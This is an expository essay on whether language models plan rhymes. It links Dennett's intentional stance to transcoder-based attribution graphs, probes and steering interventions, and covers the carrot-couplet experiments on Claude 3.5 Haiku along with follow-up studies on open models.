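# Rhyme planning, multi-step reasoning and mental descriptions of language models

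## The intentional stance and the tools for tracing a model's internal steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and this training, rather than a programmer, determines how it gets from a prompt to a reply. People mostly describe these programs in the words they use for one another. They give mental descriptions, such as that the model wanted to help, believed a false rumour, planned its answer or worked out a step in its head. For years, people could check these descriptions only against more of the model's output. Researchers can now trace some of the internal steps behind particular outputs, and in a few cases those steps look much like what the descriptions would lead us to expect.

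Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes a second line ending in "rabbit". A reader might say that the model planned the rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports internal activity tied to the word "rabbit" before the model begins the second line. This could mean that the reader was right, or that "planned" is only a familiar name for a mechanism and adds nothing once the mechanism is known. Deciding between these interpretations requires an account of what a mental description commits the speaker to, and a fair idea of how much the tools for tracing a model's internal steps can establish.

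### Three stances toward one machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett begins *Intentional Systems* (1971) with three ways an opponent can try to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuitry until type strikes paper. Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. In practice, people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the computer won't reply because nobody has plugged it in.

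From the design stance, the opponent ignores the computer's physics and relies on what its parts are for. Someone who has the program can work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, provided nothing malfunctions. A design-stance description can refer to small parts such as transistors and switches, larger ones such as multipliers and dividers, or still larger ones that generate strategies and test their consequences.

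From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The opponent works out the best move for a player that wants checkmate, must obey the rules and has information about where the pieces stand, then predicts that the computer will make that move. This takes no knowledge of the program, but it carries an extra risk because a flaw in the program may produce a bad move that no rational player would make. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was the intentional stance. The same person can use all three stances, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

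In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether a computer really has beliefs. He said the predictions would be the same whether one called the attributed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) names Dennett and Donald Davidson as the view's two most prominent defenders. Its main rival, representationalism, holds that in the central cases a believer must have an internal representation with the content of the belief, and that this representation must play the right part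 in the believer's reasoning and action.

The two views differ on what it takes to say that the model planned the couplet's rhyme. A representationalist will ask whether something inside the model represented "rabbit" early on and functioned as a plan. An interpretationist could accept the description based on behaviour alone, if it predicted enough of that behaviour.

An obvious objection to interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to attribute. Dennett considers the lectern in a lecture room. We could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. He replies that the attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs to fit.

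A different worry is that beliefs would exist only for observers who can't predict behavior from physics alone. Dennett imagines Martians who can compute the path of every particle on Wall Street, so they don't need the intentional stance. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

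*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a more measurable test, under which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a verbatim list. For example, listing every dot in a frame of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, while "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white", followed by a few exceptions, takes far fewer. Dennett also considers a chess-playing computer that could in principle be built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Someone could predict its moves without error by applying the rule to each of its trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. They could instead take the intentional stance and work out White's best move in a minute or so, with occasional errors. Dennett calls the pattern real because the stance saves so much computation.

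A drawback of this view is that two observers may describe the same behaviour by attributing different beliefs and goals to the system, each making some errors, and there may be no deeper fact to settle which of them is right. For Dennett, whether a similar pattern also exists inside the system is a separate empirical question.

### How a language model computes

A chess program has source code, so anyone who reads it can take the design stance. A language model has no comparable description of how it works. Engineers write its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody chose what each number does. One can think of the tracing tools as an attempt to recover a design-stance description after training.

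The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Attention layers move information between positions, so the computation at the end of one line can use the word at the end of the previous line. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

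A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces one token. This procedure does not require the model to choose a rhyme word before writing it. If the model does choose one earlier, the evidence must be in the activations at earlier positions, because the text does not yet contain the word. Lindsey and colleagues use "in its head" for steps that take place during the forward pass, as opposed to reasoning that the model writes out.

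### Probes and features

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of activations. To look for rhyme plans, they could collect the activations at the end of the first line in a few thousand couplets, label each with the word that ended the second line, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeded, it would show that the activations at that point contain information about the later word. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers have used probes to find representations of honesty, harmlessness, coordinates in space and time, and the state of a game.

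A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. More seriously, it can detect information that the model doesn't use. A line like the one about the carrot ends with the sound of "grab it", which rhymes with few common English words. A probe could therefore predict "rabbit" well above chance from that sound, even if the model doesn't select the rhyme until it reaches the final word.

Features address the narrower of these problems, the need to guess in advance. Concepts are hard to read directly off a model's neurons, the individual units in its MLP layers, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of features, only a few of which may be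 active at once. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as a place, a word or a rhyme sound. People label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The label is a human judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". A list of active features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another, which is what a claim about planning describes.

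### The stand-in model and its graphs

To get at the connections, Anthropic's researchers replaced part of the model with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. A transcoder instead imitates what an MLP layer does, producing the layer's output from its input by way of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the feature activations there are

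a(k) = JumpReLU( E(k) · x(k) )

where E(k) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer n adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) · a(1) + D(2→n) · a(2) + … + D(n→n) · a(n)

with each D another matrix of learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(n) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that rises with feature activity. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which on average 235 are active at any one token.

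The copy is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for a small 18-layer test model. With the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the small model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

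An error rate like this would make a long chain of steps impossible to follow, so the researchers correct the copy for each prompt they study. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes two versions of the copy. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs as they are. A local replacement model adds back the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the original MLP outputs, so that the two match. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range, at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

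Fixing those quantities has a mathematical benefit: the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate output tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

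A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) adds up every linear path between the two. A source with activation 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target. The edges into a feature sum to its total input before the threshold, so the graph splits that input into parts and assigns each part to a source.

Raw graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with related roles by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that take images as well as text, and also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit, the set of linked features that produces the output.

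A graph leaves out some things by construction. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it can trace information moving from one token to another but doesn't show why the model moved it. A cross-layer feature can also collapse a chain of steps into one. For a prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues compared their graph with one built from single-layer transcoders. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated one another along a seven-step path. The cross-layer graph put them all in the first layer, which makes it easier to read but perhaps less faithful.

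The graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms, and give addition as an example. Work on the geometry of activations suggests that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, while attribution graphs for the same task contain features resembling entries in a lookup table. According to the review, this is because transcoders can break up geometric structure that the model really has. Pointing to the mechanism may therefore not settle whether a mental description is right, since different tools may describe the mechanism differently.

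### Interventions

A graph describes the stand-in, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test this hypothesis with interventions, in which they change the original model's activations during a run and observe the effect on the output. They can suppress a feature, add one that was absent (steering), or swap in activations from another prompt (patching).

On the addition prompt 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 by setting them to the negative of their usual value. The last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway changed little, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model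 answered 91. The interventions support the division into two pathways, but they don't confirm every detail of the arithmetic.

A probe can show that an internal state predicts a word, but not that the state affects which word the model writes. If a probe reads "rabbit" from the model's state at the end of the first line, the word may be a plan or a by-product of the rhyme sound. If suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changes how the next line ends, then the ending depended on them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarises a later study of rhyme planning by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, which requires that the internal state both predict the word before the model writes it and causally affect the word.

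Interventions can show that an output depends on something, but they don't rule out other causes working in parallel. Researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal strength to get an effect, and the model may not behave as it does when left alone. Some of the apparent confirmation is also automatic. The standard technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

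The graphs match the original model only approximately. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in a graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Short links in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, at least until someone has tested the chain by intervention.

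### The limits Anthropic states

When Anthropic released its tools for use on openly available models, it wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of what the model does. The stand-in model copies the original incompletely, and the researchers used subjective judgement to simplify it further in the published diagrams.

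Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs, which seems right. A graph backed by interventions is good evidence that a mechanism operates on a given prompt, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates on other prompts. Failing to find a mechanism in a graph is weak evidence that it is absent, because the transcoder may have no feature for the concept, or the error nodes may account for the missing step. Lindsey and colleagues write that a search for dangerous reasoning that used their methods and found none should lower suspicion of the model only very modestly.

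## What planning a rhyme means, and how it was tested in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on the right sound and also make sense after the first line. A model can do this in at least two ways, and you can't tell from the finished couplet which one it used. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with the carrot couplet in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. If the model improvises, it writes word by word and chooses between rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" only at the final position. If it plans, it settles on "rabbit" in advance and chooses the other words so that the line ends there.

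If the model improvised, an attribution graph for "rabbit" should show one path for the rhyme sound and another for the sense of the line, meeting at the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its researchers expected to find this circuit. If the model planned, the graph should show features for "rabbit" at some earlier position, linked to the end of the line.

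Planning in this sense has two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a word before writing it, and this representation later causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead to the planned word. The model still writes from left to right, but the planned end of the line affects the middle, which is why this part is called "backward". A model could plan forward without planning backward. For example, it might represent "rabbit" at the end of line one, write the same second line it would have written without that representation, and then end the line with "rabbit".

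### Three sets of criteria

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, Condition 1 requires the model to have a representation of a token or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. This excludes the next token. Condition 2 requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning one that t fits into. In their simplest example, a model might complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model hasn't written yet. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", that representation meets Condition 2.

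Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) start from a looser definition in *What's the Plan?*. They define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a goal word, and backward planning as using those representations to write the words that lead up to it. A representation that fixes only the rhyme sound "-ight" therefore counts as forward planning, even if the model does not yet favour "night" over "light". They also distinguish implicit planning, which takes place in the activations, from explicit planning, which the model writes out. For planning to count as successful, they require that the early representation causally affect the goal word and that the words in between make that word more likely.

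They test the last requirement by regeneration. One of their couplets is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years ...". They remove the first line and the final word, then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that a rhyme is due. If lines written to rhyme with "brick" still lead to "-ick" words more often than lines written for other rhymes do, the middle of the line must have been steering the model towards that ending.

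Nainani and colleagues give the most formal criteria, which they wanted a semi-automated procedure to be able to apply to any task. Each feature f at layer l has a decoding direction W(l, f), the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream when active. Multiplying this direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts activations into a score for every token, shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. The feature passes the first criterion, Future-Token Encoding, if a future token is among the K highest-scoring tokens.

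To test the second criterion, Precursor Influence, the experimenter subtracts α × W(l, f), with strength α > 0, from the residual stream at an earlier position and lets the model write the rest again. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one later token on the way to the goal changes, and the goal token disappears from the output. By this definition, a model is planning when a single feature passes both tests. A feature that encodes the future word but affects the output only immediately before that word appears counts as improvisation.

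Nainani and colleagues also have a "can't say" category for two kinds of cases. In the first, the prompt already contains the goal word, so the model may just be using that earlier occurrence. In the second, the intervention reduces the output to nonsense. In one programming task, pushing against an opening bracket turned the rest of the program into repetitions of "the", which reveals little about whether the model had been planning to write the bracket.

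| Criteria | What the early state represents | Required effect on the goal word | Required effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A token or concept | Causes the model to write it, beyond the next token | Causes a context that the word fits into |
| Maar and colleagues, for successful planning | Properties of the goal word, such as its rhyme sound | Causally affects it | Makes the goal word more likely |
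| Nainani and colleagues | One particular future token | The word disappears after suppression | The next token and at least one other change |

A model could meet some of these criteria and fail others. If it fixed the rhyme sound early and the word late, it could pass the test of Maar and colleagues but fail that of Nainani and colleagues, who look for a particular token. Nainani and colleagues also require the words in between to change under suppression, but they don't require the original words to have suited the planned ending. This part of their test is fairly easy to pass, because almost any strong disturbance early in a line will change some later words. Hanna and Ameisen look for evidence that the words in between suit the planned ending, which is more telling but, as they acknowledge, harder to quantify.

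### Why reading out the future word is not enough

All three groups require an intervention because a future word can be easy to predict from a model's activations even when the model hasn't planned it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the activations at "2" could learn from the regularity of the sequence that the token three places later will be "8". But the model may not represent 8 at that point, since it can get each number by adding 2 to the one before. A probe would do just as well on a model that always writes the same token, which involves no planning.

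Hanna and Ameisen also ran an experiment that showed this gap in real models. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked models to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They kept only the four most common animals. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An earlier study of that model had presented similar scores as evidence of planning.

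They then tested whether the model used the information the probe had found. They replaced the activations at that last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal depended on that state, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. So in most of these cases the decodable state at the last token did not fix the choice, though the model could still have chosen the animal from information stored at earlier tokens, which the patch left untouched. The sentences themselves also gave little sign that the model had prepared for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

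Ma and Rui (2026) explain in *Where's the Plan?* how unused information of this kind could arise in a couplet. The newline after the first line may attend strongly to the rhyme word just before it, and so contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation uses it from there. They call a state "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it, and a "causally active planning site" if replacing it redirects the rhyme. They could decode the rhyme at the newline in many open models but redirect it from there in only one, which supports the distinction.

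A causal effect on the final word satisfies only half of the definition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would satisfy Condition 1. Condition 2 also requires the Austin representation to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital is. The model has retrieved the capital early but has not used it to choose the words that lead up to it. A test of rhyme planning therefore has to examine the middle of the line as well as its end.

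### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the most likely token at each step. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then computed an attribution graph backwards from the last word.

Important parts of the graph were at the newline position, before the second line had begun. Features active at the word "it" fed into features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which activated features for whole words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features at the newline had positive links to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, which raised the score of the token "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for parts of possible endings, such as words with the "ab" sound of "grab", so the match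 in sound between "grab it" and "rabbit" covers both syllables.

The word features seem to be ordinary ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe a "green" feature that plays the same role in another poem. It also activates on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including on misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features in the models they studied also represent a word wherever it comes up and aren't specific to planning. Evidence of a plan therefore has to come from where the "rabbit" feature is active and what it does there, not from its label.

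On its own, the graph shows forward planning in the stand-in model. The stand-in represents a particular word six words before its place in the line, and the graph's links run from that representation to the output. Lindsey and colleagues then tested for forward planning in Haiku itself by changing its activations at the newline.

### Changing the word at the newline

When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", which Maar and colleagues give as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This meets Condition 1, because the ending depended on a representation that was active well before the model reached the end of the line. The new ending was also the other candidate that the graph had shown at the newline, whereas an intervention that merely disrupted the model might have produced any word, or a line that didn't rhyme.

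In another test, the researchers injected the "green" feature at the newline, and Haiku wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. They also suppressed and injected features for rhyme sounds, and report that the features at the newline strongly influenced the probabilities of the line's final word.

Injecting "green" shows that a word feature placed at the newline is enough to set the ending. Injection alone wouldn't show that Haiku normally works this way, since the later layers might respond to a signal that they never receive in ordinary use. Ma and Rui raise this concern about their own patching results, which don't yet show whether the model normally reads the state at the newline or responds to it only when someone has put it there. The case for Haiku is stronger because the model activated the "rabbit" features without any intervention, and suppressing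 them changed the ending, which shows that the usual ending relied on them.

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the position of the intervention. At one token after another, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", strengthened the one for "green", and measured the probability that the line would end with a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline, which was also the only position where the planned-word features were active.

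Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims in this result: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the newline rather than the token just before the rhyme, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone is not evidence of planning, because a model that improvised every rhyme would also show a single sharp peak, right before the rhyme, where an intervention can directly bias the next word. The evidence for planning comes from the other two claims, and both hold in Haiku's couplet. The next word after the newline was "His", so a direct effect on the next word can't easily explain the result.

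The sweep covers only one poem, and Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues report neither how strongly they steered nor how probable the new word was without steering. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, the best steering strength varied 25-fold across combinations of model and transcoder, and the choice of injected feature could change the size of the effect by orders of magnitude. Readers therefore can't tell how strongly the researchers had to steer Haiku, or whether another reasonable choice of feature would have worked as well.

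### How the planned word affects the rest of the line

To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the newline appeared in this graph too. They promoted "like" through a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

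The word "is" in the Texas sentence could not provide this evidence. "His hunger was" suits either ending, but "like a starving" needs to be followed by a noun for something that can starve, and "a powerful" suits "habit" much better than "rabbit". The word at the newline therefore affected a choice three words before the rhyme, in a way that made the rhyme fit. Haiku meets Hanna and Ameisen's Condition 2, at least on this couplet.

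The criteria of Nainani and colleagues apply to one predicted word at a time. Suppressing "rabbit" left "His hunger was" unchanged, so this comparison doesn't show that the model was planning for "rabbit" as it wrote those words. The fourth word changed from "like" to "a", a later word changed from "starving" to "powerful", and "rabbit" disappeared, which are the three changes that Precursor Influence requires. The prompt doesn't contain "rabbit" and the new line is good English, so neither reason for a "can't say" verdict applies. Future-Token Encoding would need a separate measurement, because Lindsey and colleagues identified their features by the text that activates them and by their links in the graph, not by ranking the tokens each one directly promotes.

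Maar and colleagues would count the line as successful backward planning only if "His hunger was like a starving" makes "rabbit" sufficiently more likely. Someone who saw those words without the first line might well guess "wolf" or "dog". The words suggest an animal, but the rhyme is still needed to narrow the choice to "rabbit". Maar and colleagues devised their regeneration test after the Haiku experiments and applied it to open models, so there is no Haiku result to compare.

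Lindsey and colleagues also repeated the interventions while letting Haiku write the whole second line from scratch. They drew 500 samples for each experiment to estimate the probability of each final word. The interventions changed the line's structure as well as its ending, so the effect wasn't limited to one word such as "like".

### The larger sample of poems

Most of this evidence comes from one couplet. To test whether the effect was more general, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features from their earlier work. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received each word once, that would be about 35 of 50 lines, so the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

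In the published examples, Haiku adapted its lines to the injected words. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without intervention, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected. Across the four poems shown, three of the "green" lines end in a pair of adjectives, such as "wet and green", and three of the "rabbit" lines end in a comparison with an animal. The same kind of comparison appeared in the carrot couplet, where the "rabbit" features promoted "like". The adapted lines don't always make sense. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" line was "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

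The researchers present these examples as successes, but in one of them they injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain and Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which ends in a different word. This makes it somewhat unclear what the 70% figure counts. It also suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents something broader than the token "rabbit". That would be compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which allows a planned concept, but it fits less well with Nainani and colleagues' requirement of one particular token.

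The 70% figure measures how often an inserted word took effect, not how often Haiku plans rhymes by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, which would mean that Haiku plans more often than they could see. They also suggest that Haiku may not always plan, in which case it presumably improvises some of its rhymes. The available data don't distinguish between these explanations, so nobody knows how often Haiku plans a rhyme.

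### Readings that remain open

The experiments on the carrot couplet rule out the simplest form of improvisation, in which Haiku chooses "rabbit" only at the last position. If Haiku had worked that way, suppressing a feature at the newline should not have replaced "like a starving" with "a powerful". Several weaker readings are still possible, and they differ in how much "planning" involves.

Haiku may have had several candidate words at the newline without settling on one. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active there, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering more than one possibility. The final choice could have come later, perhaps at the word "like", which suits only one of the two. None of the three sets of criteria excludes this. They require an early representation of a word to affect the line and its ending, and the representation of a leading candidate can do both.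 But people often mean more than this by a plan, since someone who has planned to end a line on "rabbit" has normally ruled out "habit" by the time they start writing.

Alternatively, the "rabbit" features may set a topic more than an ending. Text about animals contains many comparisons, so a general push towards rabbits could produce "like a" without any representation of where the line should finish. The line about the hare partly supports this reading. But the injected words usually came at the end of the line, where a rhyme belongs, even though a line can mention a rabbit or the colour green anywhere. By contrast, when Jacopin injected words at the newline in small open models, they mostly came out as the first word of the next line. Something in Haiku seems to delay the word until the end. The graph can't fully explain how, since it doesn't show why the last position draws on the newline.

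The interventions may also exaggerate how much the normal line depends on the newline features. Lindsey and colleagues generally suppress features by pushing them below zero, which goes further than switching them off. A strong negative push on "rabbit" could make the model avoid the word when it would otherwise have reached it by another route. Setting the features to zero and reporting how often "rabbit" still appeared would give a better estimate of the dependence. The graph for "like" and the switch to "habit" make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artefact of this kind, but neither measures the size of the natural effect.

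Outside researchers can't settle these questions on Haiku itself because its weights and transcoder are private. Maar and colleagues conclude that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the findings, and both they and Jacopin used open models instead.

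## Whether other language models plan their rhymes

Researchers have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, which anyone can download. These models range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Their names usually include the size, as in Gemma 2 2B. One group concludes that planning is universal, while others find little or no sign of it. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how each group defined a plan and where in the couplet it intervened.

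### The carrot couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both of their tests at any step leading up to the rhyme, so by their criteria the model improvised.

They then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contained about 26,000 features, enough to recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "must" or "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find a similar circuit in Haiku.

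Nainani and colleagues did find planning in the same model, by the same criteria, on some of 60 short Python problems that it could solve. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active, eight tokens before the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the sorting rule. The comma is useful only if a rule follows it, so this looks like a small piece of backward planning.

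Another of their cases is harder to accept. To compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), the model wrote a formula containing the factor n + 2. The earliest feature that passed the tests for "2" was in the model's first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the problem. The words "tetrahedral number" presumably came after "find", and a model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. If so, the activations at "find" couldn't have contained a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still made the model switch to a different method, which suggests that an intervention can pass the test just by disturbing the computation.

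### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The clearest evidence of planning in open models involves much shorter distances than a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B on sentences such as one ending in "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun that follows. Most nouns take "a", so a model that ignored the noun could do fairly well by always writing "a", as the two smallest models did. The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

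In the attribution graphs for the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and feed into features for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such noun features to zero, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When they multiplied the noun features by five in examples a model had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail without this change. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a". That makes sense if "a" is the default and the noun matters mainly when the model has to override it.

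The "accountant" feature promotes the token "an" mostly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained, the effect was much weaker. This counters the sceptical view that the feature just pushes directly towards "an", without any planning. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for their second task, in which five dogs become one and the model must continue "Now there" with "is 1". The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they had the number but failed to use it in choosing the verb.

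Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in all 23 of their models. When they asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" and steered the activations at the end of the question towards "whale", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. In a small follow-up on Gemma 3 27B, they asked how many of seven keys remain after four are lost, and steered the model from "3" towards "1". It wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. This was one of their best prompts, though, and on average steering changed the number in fewer than one case in ten.

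These experiments meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions fairly well, but the planned word is only a token or two away. A rhyme is often six or more words away, and the model can put off choosing it at each of those words.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

The broadest study of rhyme planning is also by Maar and colleagues. Their 23 models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and range from 1B to 32B, and they conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism". They worked with ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer from one family to another, they computed

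s = 1.5 × (mean activation for the new family − mean activation for the old one)

from 85 lines per family, always at the same position near the end of the line. They then added s to the activations at that one token of a new first line, using whichever layer and position worked best, and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair of families.

In most models, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", for instance, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change began several words before the end.

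The regeneration test measured backward planning by having a model finish a second line without seeing the first. The chance level was how often the model produced words from the other rhyme families. Every model scored above chance on unsteered lines. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to their own rhymes. The words in the middle of the line therefore contain some information about the coming rhyme, and steering changes that information along with the rhyme.

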